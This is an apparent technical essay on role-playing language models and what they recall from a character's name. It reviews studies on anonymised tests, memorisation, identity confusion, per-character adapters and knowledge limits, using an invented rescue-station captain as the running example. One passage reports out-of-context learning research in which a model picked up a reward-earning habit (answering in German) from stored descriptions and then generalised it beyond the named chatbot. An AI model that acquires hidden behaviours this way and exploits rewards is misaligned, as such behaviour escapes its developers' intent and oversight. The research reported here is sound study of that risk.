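### How a name calls up stored facts

The model receives a name as a few tokens, perhaps "Il", "sa" and "Wren". "Wren" is ambiguous by itself, since it can refer to a bird, an architect or a member of the Women's Royal Naval Service. The model's layers combine the tokens and add information that the weights associate with the whole name to the activations at the end of the name. When the model later writes a reply, it can draw on those activations through attention, which lets the computation for one token use numbers from earlier tokens. A question about Wren's family would bring out the brother, and a question about her work would bring out the rescues.

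A model is much better at recalling a fact from a name than a name from a fact. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". The fine-tuning does not make the model more likely to give Smith's name when asked who was mayor of Icardsville that year. A model that has only read "Ilsa Wren commands the station at Far Harbour" might therefore know where Wren works but fail to name the station's commander. This matters less for a famous character, because the pretraining data will usually include the fact in both orders.

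### Taking the name away

In an anonymised evaluation, the tester removes the character's name so that the model must rely on the description. Peng and Chen did this with the 77 characters of *CharacterEval*, the Chinese benchmark with a scorer trained on human ratings. They put the names back before scoring, so that the scorer would not penalise a reply for containing a placeholder. The table shows the average scores for consistency with the character, from 1 to 5:

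| Model | With the name | Without the name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. Half of it came from the score for the character's physical behaviour, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607. The three knowledge scores fell by only about 0.05 each, and Llama's rose slightly. This is surprising if a name mainly supplies facts. The profiles may already have contained most of the facts the model needed, but the scorer is also poor at judging whether knowledge is accurate and could easily have missed a real loss.

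On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o mini compared each pair of replies with the character's original answer and picked the reply written with the name more often. Peng and Chen conclude that earlier role-play results may have depended partly on what models had memorized about famous characters. That is plausible, but on CharacterEval the evidence for it comes almost entirely from GPT-4o.

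The other models may also have identified the character. Peng and Chen replaced only the name of the character being played, so an anonymous Harry Potter still had friends called Ron and Hermione. In one of their samples, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy about his first flying lesson. The anonymous Malfoy replies with details about Longbottom's Remembrall, a magical reminder, though she had not mentioned it in her question. The details could have come from the profile, but a model that had learned the books could have supplied them without it. The clearest difference was in tone. The named Malfoy scoffs and says that of course he remembers, while the anonymous one begins with a polite "Yes, I recall".

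Removing a clue worth 100 to 1 makes little difference if the remaining clues are worth thousands to 1. If Wren were famous, a tester who wanted to hide her identity would also have to rename Rook, Pike, Hale and the station. Even then, a captain with a drowned brother and a colleague who falsified the log would be easy to recognise, and changing those facts would make her a different character. Peng and Chen acknowledge that nicknames, friends and well-known traits can give a character away. Their results therefore probably underestimate how much models rely on what they learned about a character in training.

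### Known and invented characters with full profiles

Another approach is to compare famous characters with invented ones, which no model can recognise. Jun and colleagues did this with 211 characters, giving both groups similar profiles. For the famous characters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised fan wiki pages into a template with 28 fields, covering personal details, personality, relationships, motivations and abilities.

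The invented characters began as random combinations of attributes such as age, occupation, personality and genre. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the incoherent combinations, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote stories about the rest, three characters at a time. Claude then summarised the stories into the same template. The profiles averaged about 160 separate facts for the known characters and 135 for the invented ones.

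In interviews, known and invented characters scored almost alike, although the known characters' small advantage was statistically significant with two of the five models. In scenes with several characters, the invented ones scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher out of 100. The largest difference was with DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 42.6 for invented characters and 38.1 for known ones. Human raters saw little difference between the two groups, at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale.

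Jun and colleagues also checked two of the models by swapping the personal details of each known character with those of the most similar invented one, leaving the rest of both profiles unchanged. If a famous identity helped a lot, one of the two mixed profiles should have scored better than before. Both scored slightly lower in the interviews, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, probably because the new details clashed with the rest of the profile. In the scenes, scores changed by about one point at most.

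It is not clear why the invented characters did better in scenes. Jun and colleagues suggest that a model's stored version of a famous character competes with the supplied profile and scene. In tests of 6 to 24 turns, scores for known characters declined as the scenes got longer, while those for invented characters held steady or often improved. The researchers also found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attended more to its own recent text when playing known characters. But it attended to the profile about equally for both groups, and attention measurements do not show where a fact came from.

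There are simpler explanations too. A language model wrote the invented characters, so they may be more conventional and easier for other language models to play. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have scored famous characters more strictly because its training data covered how they behave in the original works.

The format of the profile mattered as little as the character's fame. Jun and colleagues had a model rewrite every templated profile as continuous prose with the same content. In interviews, the difference between the two formats was at most 0.07 points and never significant. In scenes, Qwen3-235B scored 2.5 points higher with the template and Mistral Small scored 1.5 points higher with prose, so neither format was reliably better. The study's third comparison, between moral and immoral characters, produced much larger differences.

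### When the name matters

Peng and Chen concluded that names matter, while Jun and colleagues concluded that familiarity hardly matters. But both measured small effects. The largest drop without a name was 0.09 points, and the largest advantage for known characters in interviews was 0.07 points. Both studies used five-point scales, though the scales measure different things.

The tests also differ in how much a model gains from remembering the original work. Jun and colleagues took their interviews from *PersonaGym*, where the judge grades answers against the profile, so a remembered fact would add little to the score. *CharacterEval* uses scenes from the original work, so remembering how the character talks can help.

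The studies are easiest to reconcile if the name mainly supplies what the profile leaves out. Suppose that "Far Harbour" is famous and a developer asks a model playing Wren 20 questions about her life. These invented scores show how many it might answer correctly:

| Prompt | One-sentence profile | 600-word profile |
|---|---|---|
| With Wren's name | 15 | 18 |
| Without her name | 4 | 17 |

Adding the character's name to the short profile yields 11 more correct answers, but adding it to the long one yields only one more, because the long profile already covers most of the questions. Jun and colleagues tested only long profiles.

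For an unknown series, the name would add nothing in either column. A developer who tests only famous characters with short profiles could therefore greatly overestimate how well a model will play Wren. Running all four versions of the prompt would show how much of the performance depends on the name.

### Verbatim and gist memory

A model may have memorized a character's exact words, or it may have learned what she is like. Psychologists call these verbatim and gist memory. For Wren, the line "Dawn is for the undertaker, Pike. Launch." is verbatim memory, and the fact that she puts lives before regulations is gist. The exact line is useful in the herring boat scene, but the model needs the gist to play her in a rescue that never happened in the series.

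Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, tried to separate the two kinds of memory in GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. The models' main task was to identify the speakers in television scenes with the speaker labels removed. They did about as well when told to recall the answer without reasoning as they did with an ordinary prompt. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent when the prompt told them to reason from relationships, events and personality instead of recalling.

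Jiang and Ferraro take this as a sign that the models normally rely on verbatim memory. That may be true, but the models may not have used the method they were told to use. They may also have done worse simply because the instruction ruled out part of what they knew.

Changing the names in the text is a more direct test. The researchers took 200 passages from 40 films, series and novels and asked the models which work each passage came from. They then replaced all the characters' names and asked again:

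| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Placeholders such as "P0" | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| Other names from the same culture | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Names from another culture | 40% | 24% | 32% |

The names were clearly important, but GPT-4o still recognised two in five passages after the characters were renamed. Sheldon and Amy from *The Big Bang Theory*, for example, became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. This supports the suspicion that many of Peng and Chen's characters remained recognisable, since their prompts kept the names of the characters' friends.

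Jiang and Ferraro then used names from another culture in six tests of character understanding. These were GPT-4o's scores:

| Task | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the speaker | 78.2 | 32.0 |
| Finding roles such as the criminal in a crime drama | 50.1 | 32.9 |
| Working out whom a word such as "his" refers to | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Summarising an episode | 37.5 | 28.7 |
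| Answering questions about scenes from *Friends* | 44.3 | 38.6 |
| Judging a character's personality | 56.0 | 52.0 |

The 46.2-point drop in speaker identification is the largest in the study, although the abstract gives the maximum as 45.2 per cent. Jiang and Ferraro suggest that models can often match a familiar phrase to a speaker or role, but that judging personality requires more reasoning. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, but Llama's personality score fell by 16 points, more than its scores on four of the other tasks.

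Some of the drop may have causes other than lost memory. In speaker identification, the new names are also the possible answers, so the model needs some way to learn which personality belongs to Jie Zhang. Adding short character descriptions made little difference. The researchers also tested whether people could still answer the questions, and their accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points after the names were replaced. However, only three people took part, and two of them had never seen the series, so the original names could not have helped them remember it. The test shows that the questions remained answerable, but not that a fan would have done as well with the new names.

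Telling the models to reason did not make up for the missing names. When the names were replaced, adding this instruction lowered the score in 15 of 18 comparisons and raised it in two. In *Memorization Over Reasoning?*, an earlier version of the study with the same results, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) attribute the gains to models no longer being misled by false memories of the characters. Such memories could also affect role-play. If many fans wrongly believe that Wren once apologised to Rook, a model may have learned the apology along with her name.

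For a famous character, a test built from scenes in the original work may therefore reward a model for reciting the script. The developer should also use scenes that the writers never wrote, such as the rescue in fog, so that the model has to work out how Wren would act.

### Names learned during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can attach facts to a name that the model has never encountered. Berglund and colleagues tested this with seven invented chatbots, each with its own name and habit. Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of any country mentioned. The training text described these habits but gave no examples of them. The researchers then prompted the model with a chatbot's name and a question, without mentioning the habit, and checked whether the model behaved like that chatbot.

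Fine-tuning GPT-3 on one description repeated 300 times had almost no effect. The model behaved correctly in at most 6 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. With 300 different wordings of each description, it behaved correctly in 17 per cent of cases. This is still low, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and had not been trained to follow instructions.

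The models were much better at repeating the descriptions than at acting on them. Even the smallest learned to state what each chatbot does. A model fine-tuned on Wren's profile might likewise say that she never apologises and then have her apologise in the next scene. It is therefore useful to add examples of her behaviour to the descriptions.

Berglund and colleagues made the task harder by replacing the name in the prompt with an indirect description. They trained models on separate statements that a company called Latent had released Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked only how Latent's AI assistant would reply, so the models had to connect the two facts. The best model succeeded at this kind of task in 9 per cent of cases. A prompt that asks for "the captain at Far Harbour" could fail in the same way if the training data always calls her Wren. The developer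 should use the same name in the prompt as in the training data, and include sentences that link it to her title in both directions.

Sources may disagree about the facts attached to a name, as when a fan wiki contradicts the script. In another experiment, GPT-3 was given contradictory descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets, along with evidence of which outlet was right about some of the chatbots. When one outlet was right 75 per cent of the time, the model's answers matched that outlet's descriptions for 92 per cent of the remaining chatbots. This result covers only the model's statements about the chatbots. Early tests of whether its behaviour would also match the more reliable outlet's descriptions were inconclusive.

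A habit can also appear without the name that introduced it. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA 7B to write film reviews, with a small reward for positive reviews and a much larger one for answering in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon learned to earn the larger reward, and after 500 training steps 88 per cent of its replies were in German. A model trained without those descriptions never learned to earn it.

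After this training, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The description had helped the model start answering in German, but the rewards then strengthened the habit without restricting it to Pangolin. A developer who uses rewards to make Wren terse should therefore check that other characters played by the same model have not become terse too. A persona can even form without a name, from biographical facts about an unidentified subject.

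### From behaviour back to the name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the opposite direction, from a character's replies to its name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched one of these chatbots, and asked the model what its name was and how it behaves.

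GPT-4o gave Pangolin's name more often after a conversation with German replies than without any examples. Both models otherwise struggled to find the right name, and GPT-4o named Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels. The German replies may have helped because German answers to English questions are easy to notice and fit only one of the descriptions, whereas a high proportion of initial vowels may just look like odd writing. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

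A stored description may still help when the model doesn't produce the character's name. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels, without mentioning Axolotl. A version already trained on Axolotl's description learned to use more of these words than a version that had not been. The description seems to have made the habit easier to learn, but it is less clear whether the model linked the habit to Axolotl.

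A few of Wren's lines without her name might be enough to bring out a profile learned in fine-tuning if they are as distinctive as her remark about the undertaker. Ordinary short orders probably would not be enough, since Rook gives them too. Her name takes up only a few tokens, so there is no reason to leave it out except in an anonymised test.

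## Confusion with other characters and knowledge the character should lack

Even with her name in the prompt, a model playing Wren can say things that belong to somebody else or that she could not know. Four such errors have different causes and need different remedies. All the examples are invented:

| Error | What Wren says | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the partner's identity | "I can't swim either, Captain. I only started on Monday." | Hale is the new deckhand, and Wren is the captain. |
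| Borrowing from a similar character | "Page nine, Hale. We wait for dawn." | Rook follows the regulations. Wren would launch. |
| Knowing what lies outside the story | "Send for the helicopter." | It is 1911. |
| Knowing what happens later in the story | "Rook falsified the log." (first season) | Wren learns this in the last season. |

### Taking the partner's identity

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Me or You?*, measured how often a dialogue model confuses itself with its partner. They fine-tuned BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, on about 8,500 conversations in which people had played characters in a fantasy game. The model received both characters' names, a description of its own character and the setting. In one failure, the model played a helper, asked a hunter for some meat, and then called itself a poor hunter. At that word, it gave "hunter" a probability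 of 0.39 and "helper" 0.12.

Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with the model and marked each reply that implied a mistaken identity. They marked 6.45 per cent of replies, and 35 per cent of conversations contained at least one. When people played the same kind of characters, the figures were 1.34 and 5 per cent. A small rate per reply adds up quickly. If mistakes are independent and each reply has a probability p of containing one, the chance of at least one in n replies is:

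1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.0645, that is 37 per cent after seven replies and 93 per cent after 40.

BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens, so losing its character description as the conversation grew may explain some of the confusion. But the rate of confusion was still 7.35 per cent when Shuster and colleagues extended the limit to 1,024 tokens, which was enough for the description and the whole conversation. In one example they examined, the original model paid almost no attention to the characters' names, although it could read them. Models mistook themselves for their partner and also mistook their partner for their own character, as if Wren greeted Hale as "Captain Wren". The second mistake was the most common in a breakdown of what appear to be a few dozen mistakes.

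The researchers tried several remedies:

| Method | Replies with a mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Also training the model to identify speakers | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Choosing among candidate replies with a separate classifier | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Extra attention to the description, names and setting | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| Extra attention to the description and names, plus the classifier | 2.23% | 14.7% |

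In the best version, the model processes its character's description and both names again while it writes. A classifier then picks the candidate reply most likely to come from the right character. This version made about 65 per cent fewer mistakes, and the crowdworkers found its conversations slightly more engaging.

After being trained to identify speakers, the model picked the right one out of 427 characters 87 per cent of the time, but its own replies contained more mistakes than before. Evidently, a model can learn to recognise who would say a line without learning to write lines that only one character would say.

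These error rates are out of date, since current chat models are much larger and learn from conversations with clearly marked turns. A developer can still use the idea behind the best remedy by repeating who is who just before the reply: "You are Captain Wren. You are speaking to Hale, the new deckhand."

More recent work shows that the partner still affects how recognisable a character is. Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, had Llama 3.1 8B write conversations of eight turns between film characters and newly invented people. Some pairs belonged together, such as Harry and Sally from *When Harry Met Sally*. Others did not, such as Harry and Superman. A judge model then had to pick the speaker's biography out of three, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time:

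| Model | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 81.6% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuned on film dialogue | 70.3% | 49.6% |

The topic made little difference to the judge, which identified the fine-tuned model's speakers correctly 56.6 per cent of the time on familiar topics and 56.1 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Human evaluators found the task harder, but they too did better with familiar pairs, scoring 50 per cent compared with 37 per cent for unfamiliar pairs.

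The prompted model's higher scores are misleading, because it copied from the biographies. Its dialogue contained about 41 per cent of their rare words, compared with 5 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 6 per cent for the original films. It also copied from the partner's biography. For example, a petroleum engineer praises a glider pilot's remark about camaraderie, a word from the pilot's biography, and says that it resonates with him too. If Hale's biography says he grew up on a farm, a model that copies in this way could make Wren reminisce about farms.

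The study does not show how often a character adopts its partner's identity. The judge chose among the speaker's biography and the two most similar to it, so the partner's was an option only if it happened to be one of those two. Adding the partner's biography as a fourth option would let the same test measure this confusion.

### Why similar characters mix

A model that plays several characters normally uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one character can change the others. A single weight matrix shows how, in simplified form. Let a be the activations that reach the matrix when the prompt describes Wren in a storm, and b the activations when it describes Rook in the same storm. One training step on Wren's line changes the matrix by −ηgaᵀ, where η is the size of the step and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The output for Rook then changes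 by:

−ηg(a · b)

If a and b have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, Rook's output moves nine tenths as far as Wren's, in the same direction. If b came from the station's cook peeling potatoes and the similarity were 0.2, Rook's output would move only a fifth as far. Interference should therefore be worst for similar characters in similar situations.

Training on Rook's own scenes counteracts this confusion. With enough scenes in which the two women act differently, the model can learn to tell them apart by name and profile. A character with few lines may not provide enough training data for this, and could end up sounding like a more talkative colleague.

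### Separate models and separate adapters

The surest way to stop one character's training from changing another is to give each character a separate model, as Shao and colleagues did in *Character-LLM*. But *Neeko* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took 107.8 gigabytes of memory and 48.6 hours of training, while a single model with one LoRA adapter shared by all the characters took 13.5 gigabytes and 1.7 hours.

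Their own system, Neeko, gives each character a separate block within the adapter. If one of LoRA's two small matrices, B, has a group of columns for each of M characters, and the other, A, has the matching rows, the product that LoRA adds to the weights is a sum of separate parts:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_M A_M

Training on Wren changes only her part, not Rook's. In the main set-up, each of the eight characters has a block of rank 4, for a total rank of 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, each block has 32,768 numbers. The whole system took 13.55 gigabytes and two hours to train.

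At the start of a conversation, a small "gating network" chooses the block. It compares the user's instruction with a vector for each character's profile, so the user can ask for a character by description as well as by name. Yu and colleagues report that it chose correctly every time for the characters in the training data. But those characters came from the *Character-LLM* set, which includes people as different as Beethoven and Cleopatra. Wren's and Rook's profiles would have much more similar vectors. If the gating network picked Rook's block for "the terse officer at the rescue station", keeping the blocks separate would make the error worse, because the model would play the wrong woman throughout the conversation.

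Keeping the characters separate made little difference to the quality of the acting. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, gave Neeko an average of 5.61, the shared adapter 5.54 and the separate models 5.62. In a test where the model had to switch characters every turn without carrying over habits, Neeko scored 5.87 and the shared adapter 5.83. Because the gaps are this small and the judge is an old model, these scores are weak evidence that separate blocks reduce confusion.

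The benefit is clearer when a developer adds a character later. Training the shared adapter on a new character can overwrite what it learned about the earlier ones, whereas Neeko adds a new block and freezes the rest. Neeko scored 5.62 against the shared adapter's 5.48 in this test, and human raters also preferred its answers on three measures of knowledge.

Neeko can also create a new character without any training data, by blending the existing blocks in proportions set by the new character's profile. This deliberately mixes characters, which the separate blocks were meant to prevent. The blended character's manner of speech scored 4.27, compared with 4.83 for a character with its own trained block. If Rook were already in the system, a Wren made this way would probably be built largely from Rook's block.

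### Training one character at a time

Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *SHARP*, compared training on one character at a time with training on all of them together, using Qwen1.5 models and the *Harry Potter* series. They measured loyalty. Other characters put simple true or false claims to the protagonist, such as that dark clouds are always white, and ask whether she agrees. S is the share of false claims she fails to reject, and A is the share of true claims she fails to accept. Each of the other characters contributes:

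- friend: S − A
- enemy: A − S

The final score is the average. If Wren fails to reject 40 per cent of Rook's false claims and fails to accept 10 per cent of her true ones, Rook contributes 30 points. If the figures for a hostile harbour official are 10 and 30 per cent, he contributes 20, and Wren's score is 25. These were the results for Hermione:

| Model size | LoRA, together | LoRA, separate | Full fine-tuning, together | Full fine-tuning, separate |
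|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 10.95 | 10.45 | −3.19 | −2.39 |
| 7 billion | 12.34 | 9.03 | −3.27 | −1.84 |
| 14 billion | 10.16 | 7.29 | 6.91 | 6.68 |

With LoRA, separate training was worse at every size. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it was slightly better for the two smaller models and slightly worse for the largest. The *Harry Potter* test uses three friends and two enemies, so a model that fails to accept many true claims, whoever makes them, can score below zero. The negative scores therefore do not mean that Hermione favoured her enemies. Having more friends than enemies in the test also makes it harder to compare models that differ in how many true claims they accept.

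Kong and colleagues argue that training a separate model for each character helps fully fine-tuned models keep relationships distinct, while LoRA models benefit from the extra data when trained on all the characters together. The evidence for the first claim is a set of differences of about one point. Separate models also get less data each, so the comparison can't show how much they gain from reduced interference and how much they lose from having fewer examples.

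Loyalty is a poor measure of whether a model is playing the right character. Hermione and Ron like and dislike mostly the same people, so a model could confuse the two completely and still score well.

### A test for look-alikes

None of these studies isolates confusion between similar characters. The biography test comes closest, because its wrong options were chosen for their similarity to the right one. But a wrong answer may only mean that the lines were too vague to identify the character. The human evaluators said that several biographies often fitted and that they had to choose based on a small detail.

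A proper test would vary the similarity of the characters that share the training. The developer would train one shared adapter on Wren and Rook, and another on Wren and the cook, with the same number of scenes for each character. The same two pairs would then go into systems with separate blocks. Wren would face situations in which she and Rook behave differently, such as an order to wait or a frightening storm. With the names removed, a judge who knows the series would decide whether each reply came from Wren, Rook or the cook. These invented results show the percentage of Wren's replies that the judge assigns to Rook:

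| Adapter | Wren trained with Rook | Wren trained with the cook | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Separate blocks | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The middle column is not zero because some of Wren's lines would suit either woman. The last column estimates the interference. Each percentage is based on 100 replies, so a difference of 12 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a difference of one point easily could.

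Until somebody runs such a test, the easiest precaution is to state in the profile that Wren breaks an order to save a life and does not joke when she is frightened, while Rook obeys the order and does joke. Scenes in which the two women disagree are the most useful training examples, because both are responding to the same situation.

### Knowledge from outside the story

A user can also get a model to go outside its character's story by asking a question with a false premise. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of more than 2,000 characters and 72,000 interview questions from film scripts and Shakespeare's plays. A quarter of the questions are designed to mislead. In one, the interviewer asks Anakin Skywalker from *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock, a *Star Trek* character, influenced his decisions. A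 model with an ordinary role-play prompt answered as if the two were friends.

One remedy, RoleFact, checks the reply before the user sees it. The model drafts a reply from the character's profile and retrieved scenes, then splits the draft into single statements. Statements supported by the scenes stay. For each remaining statement, the model answers several times whether it is true in the story, and the statement stays if the share of yes answers reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6. The model then rewrites the reply without the rejected statements.

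Suppose that "Far Harbour" is famous and a user asks Wren what she learned from serving under Captain Ahab of *Moby-Dick*. With five yes-or-no questions per statement, an invented check might look like this:

| Statement in the draft | Supported by the scenes? | Yes answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren launched to the herring boat. | Yes | Not needed | Kept |
| Hale works the winch. | No | 4 of 5 | Kept |
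| Wren served under Ahab. | No | 1 of 5 | Removed |

The method is slow. Even this short reply takes 16 calls to the model: one to draft it, one to split it, three to check the scenes, ten to answer the yes-or-no questions and one to rewrite it. The method also relies on the model knowing the story. If it doesn't, its yes answers would be guesses, and the developer should accept only what the supplied material supports.

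With GPT-3.5, the results on the misleading questions were:

| Method | Share of statements that are supported | Supported statements per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with retrieved scenes | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| Keeping only what the scenes support | 0.65 | 2.8 |
| RoleFact | 0.72 | 3.7 |

RoleFact raised accuracy by 18 per cent with almost no loss of detail, although more than a quarter of the statements were still unsupported. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 0.50 to 0.62. When Sadeq and colleagues hid the characters' names, RoleFact's score fell to 0.56, which suggests that much of what the model gets right comes from its stored knowledge of the story. Suppressing all such knowledge would therefore remove correct facts as well as wrong ones.

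For these questions, the researchers assume that a character knows everything in the script, so Wren would be treated as knowing about Rook's private conversation with Pike. The score measures whether a statement is true in the story, which is a lower standard than whether the character could say it.

### Seeing the boundary and answering anyway

When a model answers a question about Spock while playing a character who wouldn't know him, it may have failed to recognise that limit, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. CHARM (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures, using 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. RoleKE-Bench (2025) tests how well models detect errors in a character's knowledge.

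In the first part of the test, for example, a model playing Shakespeare is asked whether it knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from *The Queen's Gambit*, and should say no. In the second part, a separate conversation, it is asked who taught Harmon to play chess. The options are four answers and "I cannot answer that question", which is the correct choice. Other questions are about modern things, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies.

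| Model | Declined to answer | Missed the limit and answered | Recognised the limit but answered | Recognised the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 8.9% | 72.1% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 10.5% | 52.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 4.5% | 50.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.1% | 21.5% | 37.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.4% | 2.0% | 33.6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5% | 15.8% | 24.7% | 62.6% |

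Every model failed more often by ignoring a limit it had recognised on a character's knowledge than by not recognising the limit. A better description of what Wren does not know may therefore help less than a developer would expect, because the model often already has that information.

The averages combine two kinds of question with very different results. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but answered anyway on only 4.5 per cent of questions about modern things, compared with 87.8 per cent of questions about people from other stories or periods. It recognised the limit on 643 of the 732 questions about such people, which is also 87.8 per cent, so it apparently went on to answer all 643. GPT-5.5 might therefore rarely let Wren mention a smartphone but still have her answer a question about another story's heroine.

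The models did not all answer for the same reason. GPT-5.5 gave the factually correct answer in 519 of those 643 cases. In 510 of them, it also answered correctly when it played the other person, for instance when it played Beth Harmon and was asked who taught her. Han and colleagues call this "parametric override", meaning that knowledge stored in the weights overrides the role.

GPT-4o, by contrast, answered about 570 questions despite recognising the limit, but chose the correct fact in only 60 of them. Its main problem was answering when it should have declined, and most of those answers were false even in the other person's world. The study's emphasis on leaked knowledge therefore fits GPT-5.5 and Gemini much better.

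Multiple choice may also exaggerate the problem, because four plausible answers make the question look like a quiz and a model may treat it as one. In open conversation, a model playing Shakespeare could ask who Beth Harmon is. There were only 80 recognition questions about people from other stories or periods, so each result counts towards several factual questions.

Han and colleagues tested no remedy, but they suggest fine-tuning or a penalty for answers outside the character's knowledge. The protective scenes in *Character-LLM*, which train a character to be baffled by questions beyond its knowledge, are an early version of such fine-tuning. A developer could also have the model answer "Could Wren know this?" before each reply, so that the answer is in the context when the model writes her line. Han and colleagues treat their figures from separate conversations as a lower bound on how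 often models stay within a character's knowledge, which gives some reason to expect this to help.

### Knowledge from later in the story

A character can also show knowledge from later in its story, an error that *TimeChara* (2024) calls "point-in-time character hallucination". In an example from Sadeq and colleagues, Harry Potter talks in his first year at school about a charm he learns only later. Half of their dataset tests for this error, using questions about a particular scene and lines of dialogue for the character to answer. The character should know only what has happened up to that scene.

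The researchers checked 500 replies by hand and counted the statements that revealed later events. The table gives the number per 100 replies:

| Model | Scene questions, ordinary prompt | Scene questions, RoleFact | Dialogue, ordinary prompt | Dialogue, RoleFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 39.2 | 33.4 | 59.8 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.6 | 17.1 | 65.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.5 | 14.7 | 57.2 | 38.5 |

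With GPT-3.5, RoleFact reduced these errors by 44 per cent for scene questions and 33 per cent for dialogue. Many errors remained, partly because the method uses a yes-or-no question about whether a statement fits the story, without specifying how far the story has got. "Rook falsified the log" fits the story of "Far Harbour", so a model that knows the series could approve the line in the first season. The question should instead be whether Wren knows this by the current scene.

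Putting a date on every event is not enough either, because a character may learn of an event long after it happened. Rook falsified the log on the night Wren's brother died, before the first season begins. A filter that allows all past events would therefore give Wren the secret from the start. Each fact needs the date on which each character learns it:

| Fact (invented) | When it happened | When Wren learns it | When Rook learns it |
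|---|---|---|---|
| Wren's brother drowned. | Before the first season | Before the first season | Before the first season |
| Rook falsified the log. | Before the first season | Last season | Before the first season |
| Wren launched to the herring boat. | First season | First season | First season |

Before each reply, a program can then select the facts that the character has learned by that point in the story. In a first-season scene, it would include the falsified log in Rook's prompt but not in Wren's. The table also keeps Rook's private conversations out of Wren's prompt, which checking a statement against the whole script cannot do.

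This filter removes the information completely for an unknown series, unless the developer has fine-tuned the model on later seasons. If the series is famous, the model's weights still contain the ending, so the developer also has to check the replies.

Wren's profile for the first season should say what she believes at that point, as well as leave out what she has yet to learn. She trusts Rook completely and should defend Rook if someone questions the log. Even if the profile leaves out the forgery, a model with information about the ending might make Wren suspicious without ever mentioning the forgery.

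### Fewer mistakes or better acting

Checks that remove doubtful statements can also remove what makes a character worth talking to. When Sadeq and colleagues kept only what the retrieved scenes supported, human raters scored factual accuracy at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary prompt, but the score for manner of speech fell from 5.2 to 4.3. RoleFact did better on both, with 6.1 for accuracy and 5.3 for manner of speech. Raising its threshold lets through fewer facts from later in the story but also makes the replies less informative.

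FURINA, a role-play benchmark from 2025, found a similar trade-off across models between role-playing well and avoiding hallucinations. A developer who relies on a single role-play score could therefore choose a livelier Wren who invents more.

Part of the conflict comes from how a character declines to answer. "I cannot answer that question" is the correct choice in CHARM, but it sounds like the default assistant. If a user asks Wren about Ahab, she can reply "Never served with him. Mind the winch," which stays within what she knows and still sounds like her. Fine-tuning examples and profiles should show her refusing this way, and a test should score whether she refuses correctly separately from whether she sounds like herself.

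## Loss of the character over a long conversation

A Wren who says "Never served with him. Mind the winch" at turn 5 may politely explain the limits of her knowledge at turn 40. This gradual movement away from the assigned persona is persona drift, and it can take several forms. In these invented replies from late in a conversation, Hale has asked whether to launch for a man on a wreck:

| Form of drift | Wren's reply | What is wrong |
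|---|---|---|
| Catchphrase without judgement | "Dawn is for the undertaker, Hale. We wait." | The line is hers, but the decision is Rook's. |
| Generic reply | "The sea is a cruel mistress. We must be brave." | Any fictional captain could say it. |
| Default assistant's voice | "That's a difficult decision. Here are three factors to consider." | Wren gives orders, not lists. |

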